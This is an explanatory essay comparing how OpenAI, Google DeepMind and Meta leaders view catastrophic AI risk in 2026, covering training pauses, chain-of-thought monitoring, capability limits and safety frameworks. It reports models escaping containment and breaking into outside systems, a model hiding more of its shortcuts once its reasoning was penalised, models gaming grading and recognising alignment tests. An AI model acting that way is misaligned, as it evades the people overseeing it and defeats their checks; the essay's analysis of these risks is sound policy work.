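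On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was about to release, had reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI defines a model at that level as one that can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal. It added that Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face attack. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required the company to slow Astra's development until it had suitable safeguards.

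On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for the latest models it meant to release (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). Reinforcement learning is a later stage of training, in which a model tries tasks and the developer rewards it for good results. OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it looked for more evidence of alignment in smaller runs. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company moved resources towards safety. *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) notes that Anthropic saw no need for a pause of its own at the time.

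In the new monitoring system, detectors check a model's internal activity at every word fragment it produces. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. If a model has probably broken through a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

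These precautions were not enough. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), an internal research model escaped from a restricted training environment on 20 September and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. This second pause was shorter than the first but much broader. It came only a month after OpenAI had described its stronger containment, which suggests that the company was overconfident in its safeguards.

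OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes what the company has changed since. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and OpenAI's strongest models continually test the containment for weaknesses. A central system can stop a training job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. That doesn't include the time before the order, and the August rules gave staff up to 30 minutes to decide whether an alarm was real. A model must also pass a review before it moves from research to use by staff, and again before release.

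OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls the standard of rigour in those industries an "aspirational north star", so for now an OpenAI safety case offers considerably less assurance than one for a nuclear reactor.

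### Why OpenAI's chief scientist wants to slow down

OpenAI's most detailed explanation of its alarm is *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), which Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, published on 6 September, between the two pauses. He expects that progress could continue at its present speed into recursive self-improvement, and he fears that "no one is prepared" for the consequences.

His main technical worry is generalisation, meaning whether a model keeps to the values it learned when it meets situations unlike those in training. Developers mostly use two methods to teach those values, and he finds a weakness in each:

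- **Rewarding good behaviour** works well on average but can fail in unfamiliar situations. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents respected a rule against manipulating people while breaking out of bounds in other ways.
- **Building on good character** that a model has picked up from its first training data can fail under pressure. If developers then train the model hard to achieve difficult goals, it can learn to bend its good-sounding reasoning to fit the goal.

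OpenAI has relied on monitoring to catch such failures. Its models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. OpenAI tries not to reward or punish what they write in it, so that they have no direct incentive to hide bad intentions. Pachocki says this method is becoming less reliable. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and OpenAI often has to supervise those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing anything down.

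He concludes that no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He wants mandatory safety standards, which outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce. Altman made a similar request that month. He told the UN Security Council that countries should adopt shared standards, and both he and Amodei said that frontier models needed regulation and independent testing before release, according to ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026). OpenAI also requested common measurements and incident reporting in *Building standards for the next phase of AI*. Altman's position is now far from the one he held in May 2025 and closer to his 2023 position, though not identical to it, because independent testing doesn't have to mean a government licence.

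OpenAI's research priorities have changed less. Pachocki writes that the company is steering its research towards recursive self-improvement because he sees no other way to stay at the frontier. He doubts that greatly speeding up AI research is right for the field as a whole. He also argues that the world needs more capable models to defend itself against dangerous ones. His argument about staying at the frontier is close to Amodei's case for taking part and has the same weakness, since every company can use it to justify keeping up with the others.

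On the same day as Pachocki's essay, OpenAI published a post about how much AI was speeding up its work. Fortune (2026) reported that experiments per researcher had reached a record in mid-August. OpenAI announced its first pause around the same time, so a company can do research faster than ever while holding back its largest training runs.

### A limit on how clever AI may become

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and Brockman propose that AI companies agree on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. The limits could loosen as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. A company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender human control, though they also think it "imperative to continue building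 smarter AI".

The proposal is based on a more pessimistic view of alignment than OpenAI's text from a year earlier, which treated alignment and control as technical problems to solve before deployment. Altman and Brockman now write that even if AI is perfectly aligned, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). If they are right, better alignment research cannot remove the danger by itself, and some limit on capability is also needed.

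To set the limits, they need a way to measure capability. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, had suggested one on 22 November. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen before. The tester shows the model a passage one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and notes the probability p that it gave to each token that actually came next. For N tokens,

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

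and perplexity is e raised to that number. A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower is better. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists Pachocki's log-perplexity figures, which the table converts to perplexities.

| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What Pachocki associates with it |
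|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.7 | GPT-3.5 |
| 0.91 | 2.5 | GPT-4 |
| 0.76 | 2.1 | A model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68–0.70 | about 2.0 | "Further transformative capabilities", which he expects |

Perplexity measures the result of pretraining and doesn't count what a model gains by reasoning step by step. This apparent flaw fits Pachocki's worry about monitoring. An overseer who reads a model's written reasoning will miss whatever the model can do without writing, and Pachocki thinks better pretraining is increasing that ability. A limit on perplexity would therefore restrain some of the capability that is hardest to monitor. Altman and Brockman tie the first threshold to whether people can still monitor what models do.

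Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respect it, or what would happen to a company that didn't. Pachocki had suggested possible enforcers in September, but the November post names none.

### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but thought perplexity was a poor basis for limits. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) sets out several of his objections.

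Each company tests its models on its own private code, so a score of 0.76 at OpenAI isn't comparable to a score of 0.76 at Anthropic. The score also leaves out everything a model learns after pretraining. Kaplan gives the example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1, which both have a log-perplexity of about 0.904 but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. He also considers the measure easy to game.

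His most serious objection is that an agreement limiting only pretraining would encourage companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path". Pachocki's own essay supports this, since he warned that training a model hard towards difficult goals can teach it to reason dishonestly. OpenAI could answer that o1 gained its extra ability by reasoning in writing, which people can monitor. That answer is weaker now than it was in 2024 because, by Pachocki's account, monitoring written reasoning is becoming less reliable.

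Mowshowitz (2026) had already raised similar problems in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. He noticed that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score about the same despite being released almost three years apart, which means that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came from later training. He still wants every company to publish its scores, since changes between one company's successive models are informative even when comparisons between companies aren't. He also quotes a harsher comment from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI companies, that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which score. This is a problem for any limit on perplexity, because setting one safely requires knowing which capabilities appear just beyond it.

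Neither side disputed that the industry needs limits on capability. Kaplan wanted evaluators embedded in the companies, as Amodei had proposed, and Pachocki told an interviewer in December that "we must establish a stopping point". A limit covering both perplexity and the abilities a model gains in later training would meet Kaplan's main objection, though the companies would still have to agree on a test for those abilities.

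### Three dismissals

On 9 October, between the second pause and these proposals, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press gave both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

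The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. According to Korbak, the company complained about the manner of communication with METR, an outside evaluator, and talking to METR was part of the job. The three also wrote in a letter that they feared what OpenAI said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right without knowing what the researchers shared and what permission they had. A company may have good reason to control secrets about its models, particularly those that are dangerous in the wrong hands. But an outside evaluator is only useful if staff can speak to it frankly, and a broad rule about sensitive information could prevent that even if nobody at OpenAI meant to silence anyone.

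Other OpenAI employees have warned publicly about catastrophe. Axios reported that Leo Gao, who signed the July employee letter, compared the coming acceleration to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction". His statement is only weak evidence that OpenAI tolerates dissent, because Altman was also calling for a slower pace that month. It would take more courage to say that OpenAI's safeguards are inadequate, or to give METR information that the company would rather keep private. The dismissals of the three researchers make silence harder to interpret, since an OpenAI safety researcher who has said nothing critical since October may be satisfied with the company's approach or worried about losing a job. The dismissals don't show how dangerous the three researchers or their former colleagues think AI is.

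## Do Google DeepMind and Google take the same view?

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, wants an industry body with the power to coordinate a slowdown in AI development. Sundar Pichai, who runs both Google and its parent company, Alphabet, has said that the biggest risk "could be missing out". Pichai now has more direct control of the laboratory than before. On 5 August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive to become its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. According to *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026), Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations and the Gemini models and reports to Pichai, but does not have the title of chief executive.

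### A risk that is "not zero"

Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer, signed the 2023 extinction statement. When Fortune asked her three years later how likely extinction was, she answered, "It's not zero," and said that anything more exact would be a guess. She also thought that not talking about the risk would be irresponsible, as Royle (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out*. A French news report, *Google DeepMind lance Institut DeepMind, un groupe de réflexion*, attributes much the same answer to Hassabis.

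"Not zero" is compatible with almost any estimate, as is a signature on the 2023 statement, so it can't show that DeepMind's leaders are less worried than Dario Amodei, who estimates 25%. According to Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI*, Hassabis and Amodei both rejected extreme "doomer" scenarios at a joint session in Davos in January 2026, but accepted that increasingly autonomous systems carry real risks.

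Hassabis explains his view best in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, an essay he published on 14 July. He calls his attitude "cautious optimism" and is confident that people can deal with the technical risks, "but only if we give ourselves the time and space" to do it properly. He writes that neither the field nor society is currently doing so, because companies and countries are locked in a race.

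He has singled out one technical danger, deception by AI systems, which he called "incredibly dangerous" in 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute. A model that can fool its testers undermines all the other safety tests, since it might behave well only while someone is watching. In the July essay, he asks for tests that look for signs of deception and for models to keep producing reasoning that people can read.

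### Less time than expected

Hassabis and Shane Legg, another co-founder and DeepMind's chief AGI scientist, both shortened their forecasts during 2026.

| Month in 2026 | Who | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| January | Hassabis | 50% chance of AGI by the end of the decade |
| June | Hassabis | AGI in three to five years |
| September | Legg | 50% chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028 |
| October | Hassabis | AGI in two to three years |
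| November | Legg | More than 50%, provisionally 65%, for "minimal AGI" before 2028 |

The June and October figures come from the Chinese news site 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), which drew on a Wall Street Journal interview. Legg's September figure comes from 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), also in Chinese, and his November figure comes from Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026).

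Legg and Hassabis are forecasting different things, so Legg's seemingly shorter timeline doesn't necessarily conflict with Hassabis's. Hassabis means a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human brain. Legg's "minimal" version requires less. It is apparently close to the definition he gave in a 2023 talk, which was an agent that can do the kinds of cognitive things people typically can. Both forecasts could be right if, for example, the minimal version arrived in 2027 and the full one in 2029.

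Hassabis's optimism depends on having enough time, so a shorter forecast should make him less optimistic, unless safety research has sped up as much as the rest of AI research. Neither forecast is itself an estimate of danger. Legg told the Financial Times in September that capabilities were improving extremely fast and must not get ahead of safety.

### Why Pichai is optimistic

Pichai made his "missing out" remark in February 2025 at a summit in Paris, where he spoke to governments about the opportunities of AI. Later that year the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him directly about p(doom). Pichai said he was optimistic, but Axios also quoted him as saying that "the underlying risk is actually pretty high".

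His reasoning was that the danger partly corrects itself. If the risk of doom became really high, everyone would have a reason to work together against it, and he trusts people to manage that. Let u be the underlying risk, meaning the chance of catastrophe if nobody makes a special effort to prevent it, and let r be the chance that people respond well enough. Then

P(catastrophe) = u × (1 − r)

Pichai thinks that r, the chance that people's response works, rises with u, the underlying risk. In an invented example, an underlying risk of 10% alarms few people, and their response has a 50% chance of working, which leaves a 5% risk. An underlying risk of 40% alarms everybody, and their response has a 90% chance of working, which leaves a 4% risk, slightly lower than in the first case. This would also explain how Pichai can worry more about missing out than about catastrophe, if he expects r to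 be very high.

People respond to the risk they can see, which may be smaller than the actual risk. Suppose the actual risk is 40% but looks like 10%, so the response has only a 50% chance of working. The remaining risk is then 20%. Deceptive AI, Hassabis's main technical worry, could create this gap, which makes it a good objection to Pichai's optimism. Competition is another problem, because even if all the companies see the danger, each may wait for another to slow down first.

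### What Google's documents treat as possible

Google takes loss of control more seriously in its technical publications than Pichai's remark in Paris suggests. In April 2025 Rohin Shah and colleagues at DeepMind, including Legg and the safety researchers Anca Dragan and Alex Turner, published *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which Google (2025) presented as a starting point for discussion with the rest of the industry. They set out to prevent harms serious enough to "significantly harm humanity" and sort the causes into four kinds: misuse by people, misalignment, honest mistakes by AI systems, and structural risks that arise when many people and systems interact with no one at fault.

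The paper concentrates on misuse and misalignment. To prevent misuse, the authors want developers to identify dangerous capabilities early and then restrict who can use them. They propose two defences against misalignment. Developers first try to train an aligned model, partly by using AI to help people supervise work they couldn't check alone. They then monitor the model and limit its access in case the training failed. This second defence implies that the authors think a company could run a misaligned model without knowing it.

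Fortune (2025) reported that the paper criticised Anthropic for putting too little emphasis on training, oversight and security, and OpenAI for relying too much on alignment research. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute called it an "admirable effort" but wanted much more.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework turns some of these worries into company policy. It defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm unless the company adds protections. Google revised the framework in February and September 2025 to cover more extreme risks, including "rogue AI". A model reaches one of these levels when it understands its own situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google can no longer rule out the model undermining human control. Google's first proposed protection at that level is automated monitoring of the model's written reasoning.

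*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, published in October 2026, describes how Google accidentally weakened that protection during a training run by applying a penalty for taking shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. The model mentioned shortcuts 61% less often, but the share of its shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone reading only the reasoning would have overestimated how much the model had improved. Google cites this result as a reason not to penalise what models write in their reasoning.

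The rest of the Argon report is more reassuring. The model did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to elicit sabotage, though in rare cases it tried to game its grading during training. But like Anthropic's August risk report, the Argon report reveals little about the systems that Hassabis thinks are two or three years away.

### Who at Google supports slowing down?

The body that Hassabis proposed in July would resemble FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. AI companies would at first volunteer their most capable models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had been shown to work, models would have to pass them to be sold in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies "if deemed necessary".

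Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis told Axios that he wanted a U.S.-led global AI watchdog running within months (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). He called present cyberattack risks "warning shots" and said that within 18 months the same capabilities, along with worse biological and nuclear ones, could be in freely available models that no government controls.

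Hassabis doesn't say what evidence would trigger a slowdown, and the body he proposes would get most of its money from the companies it might have to restrain. Testing before release also comes too late for some dangers. One of the two OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so a release test would not have applied to it.

Two weeks later, employees at several companies published the July 2026 employee letter. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) names Dragan, DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment, as a signer but mentions no endorsement by Google as a company.

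When Amodei called for a slower pace in September, Hassabis replied on X that the details needed refining but the "direction is correct", according to Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). Legg was cooler, calling the idea "worth considering". At the time, he, Hassabis and the Google executive James Manyika were launching the DeepMind Institute, which publishes essays on AGI. Their opening essay names loss of control over future self-improving systems as a risk. However, the institute warns that its essays are not "Google's official view", according to Constantin's *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (2026).

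In October Hassabis told the Wall Street Journal that rushing to regulate a technology nobody yet understands would almost certainly produce bad rules, and that bad rules are worse than none. This is consistent with his position in July, when he also wanted to try out the tests before making them compulsory. But it fits awkwardly with his forecast that AGI is two to three years away, because a voluntary trial followed by legislation could use up most of that time.

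### Why does Google sound calmer?

One explanation is that DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, a listed company, so advertisers, cloud customers and shareholders also hear what its executives say about human extinction. If this were holding DeepMind's leaders back, they would sound more worried when speaking for themselves than Google does in its official communications, and they do. Hassabis made his most urgent argument on his personal blog. According to the Future of Life Institute, Google DeepMind's corporate communications rarely mention extreme risks.

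Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist until August, left to co-found a research company and told the New York Times that working outside a public company leaves room for decisions that aren't purely in its financial interest. But he was explaining why he had started a company, and nothing he said suggests that Google had stopped anyone from talking about danger. Google also published both the April 2025 paper and the Argon report, so it does let its researchers describe serious risks, at least in technical documents that few customers will read.

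The other explanation is that DeepMind's leaders sound calm because they think the problem is easier than their rivals do. Legg has the best claim to an informed opinion, since TIME reports that he led DeepMind's technical safety team for AGI. In the 2023 talk *System Two Safety*, he suggested that the best way to build a safe AGI might be "to do the obvious thing". Under his proposal, a system that understands ethics would reason explicitly about its choices before acting, and people could check its reasoning. In one of the DeepMind Institute's first essays, Shah and Dragan wrote that a decline in the transparency of OpenAI's Astra was worrying, but argued that companies can keep building more capable models if they design them to stay transparent.

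These views are fairly optimistic, and they depend on reasoning that people can read and trust. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI thinks such reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide, and the accident in Google's own training run shows one way developers can lose it.

Even so, believing that the problem is solvable can't explain much of the difference in tone. Amodei also thinks that careful developers could make the risks "very small", and he is the most outspoken of the chief executives. Corporate constraints explain more, particularly the difference between Hassabis and Pichai, but a stock market listing doesn't by itself keep a company quiet. Amodei published his second essay on pacing eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading. He runs his company, whereas Hassabis no longer runs DeepMind, and Kavukcuoglu and Pichai now decide whether to hold back a Gemini model.

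## Does Meta reject the risk or only the remedy?

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until November 2025, was for years one of the best-known researchers to dismiss the danger outright. In 2024 he called worries about AI's threat to human existence "complete B.S.", according to a TechCrunch report that Longterm Wiki archived.

LeCun's argument is about language models, the text-trained systems behind today's chatbots and agents. He accepts that human-level AI is possible but thinks it needs a new design that learns how the physical world works from video and other sensory data. Fortune (2026) quotes him saying in January that language models succeed "because language is easy", and that they can pass the bar exam while nobody yet has a domestic robot. In remarks that Brown University (2026) published in April, he called the bet that they will reach human-level intelligence "complete BS".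 If he is right, nobody is close to building a system that could take over, and the chance of extinction is tiny however hard alignment turns out to be.

Other people at Meta were milder. In November 2023 Nick Clegg, then its president of global affairs, compared the alarm about AI to the "moral panic" over video games in the 1980s. Two months later, Meta's *On AI, Progress and Vigilance Can Go Hand in Hand* (2024) described the models of the time as databases with "a gigantic autocomplete capacity". It treated the danger as a future one without denying it, saying that preparing for future risks was important but should not distract from present ones.

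LeCun left Meta to found AMI Labs and has not changed his mind. He has "zero concerns" about human extinction and considers Dario Amodei "deluded", as Forlini (2026) reported in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. LeCun advises people to ignore AI chief executives because they have "a vested interest" in making their products sound powerful, according to Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026). He also has a financial interest, since AMI Labs has raised more than $1 billion to pursue a rival approach.

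In Seoul in October, LeCun said that AI progress is too gradual for a system to appear suddenly and rule humanity, the Korean outlet iNews24 reported. He also said that current AI only reproduces existing human knowledge, except in mathematics and software development. That exception is large because AI research consists mostly of mathematics and software. His argument is therefore weakest for recursive self-improvement, the route to disaster that most worries Amodei and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki.

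### Why Zuckerberg fears a single superintelligence

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, makes nearly the opposite forecast. In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay of 10 August 2026, he expects people to be using superintelligence "in the next few years", so he can't dismiss the danger for LeCun's reason. He had already written in July 2025 that superintelligence would "raise novel safety concerns" and that Meta would have to be careful about which models it released openly (Fortune, 2025). The August 2026 essay discusses existential risk directly, including the possibility that AI gains enough control to put "humanity in peril".

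Zuckerberg said in an interview for Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) that he is "more worried about centralization" than about any of the specific risks that others raise. He worries that one company, government or AI system might hold a superintelligence that nobody else can match. He doesn't think alignment can solve this. People want different things, so a single superintelligence would have to favour some people's values over others'.

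His safeguard is "personal superintelligence", which means giving everyone a highly capable agent that pursues its owner's goals. He writes that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would have an unfair advantage in court even when they were in the wrong, but that justice would be fairer than it is now if everybody had one. He makes the same argument about hacking, saying that widely available AI would help defenders find and repair weaknesses. He used a version of this argument to defend open-source AI before he wrote about superintelligence, as TIME reported.

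Zuckerberg's theory implies that keeping a powerful model private is dangerous in itself. In September, he said that some companies were training more advanced models without releasing them, which he called "quite dangerous", according to The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is ‘quite dangerous’*. Two months later, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models. Amodei presented the decision as caution, but on Zuckerberg's theory it made the world less safe.

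Altman also fears that a handful of companies will control superintelligence. But the lawyer example works because both sides in court have the same kind of task. Someone who releases an engineered virus needs to succeed only once, while defenders with equally clever AI still have to test a vaccine and get it to billions of people. Zuckerberg admits he is uncertain about biology. He notes that bad actors have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely done much with them, and he wants tighter control of physical materials. If harmful examples emerge, he would adjust the strategy. Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon*, by a columnist who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, objects that Zuckerberg never explains how this would handle a harm "we can't iterate our way out of". Zuckerberg's essay doesn't address the possibility that an engineered pandemic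 might leave no opportunity to adjust.

The balance also depends on the agents being different. A billion agents running on one Meta model would share that model's flaws, so they would be poor checks on each other. One critic told Chan and Ortutay (2026) that only Meta would benefit if everyone used AI that Meta had designed. Zuckerberg would like several frontier companies to offer models with different values, which should help. But by August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all reported agents going beyond their limits (Osmonbekov, 2026), so models from rival companies can evidently fail in similar ways.

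### The post of 15 September

Unlike Altman, Hassabis and Musk, Zuckerberg rejected Amodei's call for a coordinated slowdown. He did so in a post on X on 15 September, which Business Times' *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse for Months* (2026) quotes at length. He did not argue that the danger was imaginary. He argued that AI companies already have good reasons to be careful, and he relied on four premises:

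- People won't use agents that are misaligned with them, so a company that neglects alignment "will fall behind".
- Companies face "significant liability" if their models cause harm.
- Each company can slow down by itself when it needs to.
- Committing most computing power to serving people, and not to a race for recursive self-improvement, is one of the best ways to develop AI safely.

### Faults that customers cannot see

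The market premise is convincing for faults that customers notice. If an agent books the wrong flight or leaks private messages, people will switch to another, and Zuckerberg is probably right that trustworthy agents will sell better.

Customers have much less chance of noticing the faults that could lead to a catastrophe. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Meta's Muse Spark model often recognised when a scenario was an alignment test, according to Social9's *Meta Launches Muse Spark*. Recognising a test isn't misbehaviour, but a model that can do so could behave well in tests and in everyday use and still behave badly in a rare situation where it had more to gain.

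Sometimes the victim isn't a customer. On 5 August, Meta disclosed that Muse Spark 1.1 had reached the public internet during a cybersecurity test and broken into another organisation's systems. OECD's *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, attributes this to a configuration error by Irregular, Meta's testing partner. The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) asked in a letter whether Meta's containment and monitoring were adequate. Ordinary users could not detect the break-in and learned of it only because Meta disclosed it. A criminal whose agent helps him do harm also has no reason to switch to another, because the agent is well aligned with him.

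Zuckerberg's best reply is that outside evaluators can find what customers can't. He calls third-party testing "industry best practice" and wants a larger and more varied group of evaluators. If business customers read the results, a company could lose contracts over a bad report. This works only if evaluators have enough access to find hidden faults and enough freedom to publish them, and Zuckerberg would let each company decide how much of either to allow.

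### Harm larger than the company

Meta is certainly exposed to liability. The Express Tribune's *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company agreed to pay about $18 billion to settle claims by dozens of US states that it had misled consumers about its platforms' potential harms to children and teenagers. An executive who expects settlements of that size has a reason to prevent harm.

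However, a court can't take more from a company than the company has. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. Let p be the chance of an accident, H the harm it would do and W everything the company is worth. Then

expected cost to the company = p × (H or W, whichever is smaller)

expected cost to society = p × H

Suppose, with invented figures, that a safeguard costs $3 billion and lowers the chance of a $20 trillion catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. The safeguard is worth $20 billion to society. But a company worth $1.5 trillion can lose no more than that, so the safeguard would reduce its expected liability by only $1.5 billion. If liability were its only reason to act, the company would not pay for the safeguard. Liability would give it no reason to prevent extinction, because no one would survive to sue.

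A defender of liability could answer that small accidents tend to come before large ones and often have the same causes. A company that has to pay for every minor break-in will improve its containment, which also protects against a much worse break-in. This is a reasonable hope for cyberattacks but a poor one for a model that behaves well until it is powerful enough to get away with behaving badly, because such a model would cause no small accidents to learn from.

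### Pausing alone

Some companies have paused on their own, so competition evidently doesn't make all restraint impossible. Meta held back its Muse agent for several months to work on safety and security before launching it in September. "We didn't call for everyone else to do this before we would," Zuckerberg wrote. OpenAI paused parts of Astra's development in August, which Axios thought might be the first public case of a frontier company slowing a model specifically over cyber risks. Anthropic delayed training its next model in November.

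These pauses are weaker evidence that a company would stop for as long as safety required. Meta delayed a product, and Zuckerberg didn't claim that it had stopped training more capable models in the meantime. His August essay also explains why a long pause would be hard. He calls AI probably "the most competitive industry in history" and says that even a two-month advantage is "incredibly valuable". He warns that any policy that slows American releases by a month could let foreign models race ahead. If a month matters that much to the United States, it must also matter to a single company that stops while its American rivals carry on. Amodei wants companies to slow down together so that none of them falls behind by stopping alone.

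Meta's refusal makes his plan harder to carry out. A coordinated effort fails if one party doesn't comply, and Forlini (2026) argued in *Meta's Muse models reach the AI frontier* that Meta's newest models have reached the frontier. Even a company somewhat behind the leaders could spoil an agreement by catching up while they waited. Meta was behind for much of this period, which gave it a commercial reason to oppose limits.

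Zuckerberg could reply that a body with the power to set everyone's pace would centralise control over AI, which is what he fears most. But he leaves some room for coordination, writing in the August essay that if a self-improving system gives "any indication of harmful behavior", companies should "coordinate and adjust appropriately". His disagreement with Amodei is therefore partly about timing. Zuckerberg would wait for a warning sign from a self-improving system, while Amodei thinks OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face was warning enough.

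### Who gets the computing power

Zuckerberg wrote in the post that companies should commit "the significant majority of compute towards serving people" (quoted in ABC News, *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach*, 2026). He said Meta was doing this, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (*Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*, 2026).

A majority of the hardware might not be enough, for a reason that Zuckerberg himself gives. In the August essay he imagines a self-improving system that learns to get 100 times as much intelligence, or more, from each unit of electrical power. Let f be the fraction of the world's computing power that such a system uses, and k its efficiency compared with everyone else's AI. Its share of all the machine intelligence in the world would be

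share = kf / (kf + 1 − f)

If k is 100 and f is 10%, the system's share is about 92%. Even with 1% of the computing power, its share would be about half. If its discoveries spread to everybody's agents, k falls back to 1 and the share falls to f, which restores the balance. Zuckerberg says that companies copy innovations within months, but a few months could be too long when one system has such a large advantage.

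Zuckerberg calls this problem a dilemma. He writes that once AI can improve itself, a company that doesn't devote substantial computing power to self-improvement "will inherently fall behind". So Meta does plan to pursue it, with enough computing power to stay competitive. He had earlier described the self-improvement of Meta's systems as "slow for now, but undeniable", as quoted in Tom's Guide's *Zuckerberg reveals Meta’s AI superintelligence breakthrough*. The essay gives no percentage for the "significant majority", so outsiders couldn't tell whether Meta had kept to it.

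Zuckerberg also writes in the essay that letting an AI system direct its own goals is "not inherently harmful by itself", even if many people don't share those goals, provided that people keep the balance of power. Like Altman and Brockman, he wants people to stay in control, but he is willing to rely on the balance of power to contain a self-improving system whose goals conflict with people's goals.

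### What Meta's safety framework covers

Meta evidently considers loss of control a real possibility. It drew up an earlier version of its safety framework in line with international safety commitments it signed in May 2024, and added a section on loss of control in April 2026. The *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* defines this as a situation in which people lose, and can't feasibly regain, the ability to "direct, modify, contain, or shut down" AI systems that could have a significant effect on the world. Meta assumes that catastrophic harm would eventually follow. The framework's scenarios include a model that disables its monitors and AI research that outpaces the company's tests.

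Meta rates each model before adding safeguards, and the rating determines what it may do next.

| Rating | What the model could do | What Meta commits to |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Contribute substantially to a catastrophe during development, or uniquely enable one after release in a way Meta can't mitigate | Continue development only if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels" |
| High | Contribute substantially to a catastrophe if Meta releases it | Release it only with safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower |
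| Moderate or lower | Not contribute substantially to a catastrophe | Release it |

The chief AI officer and a director of alignment and risk assign the ratings. In August, Zuckerberg announced that Meta's independent directors would approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether each model met them. He says that no one, including him, should be the sole decision-maker. But he holds most of the shareholder votes and can still replace the directors, which limits how much the change constrains him.

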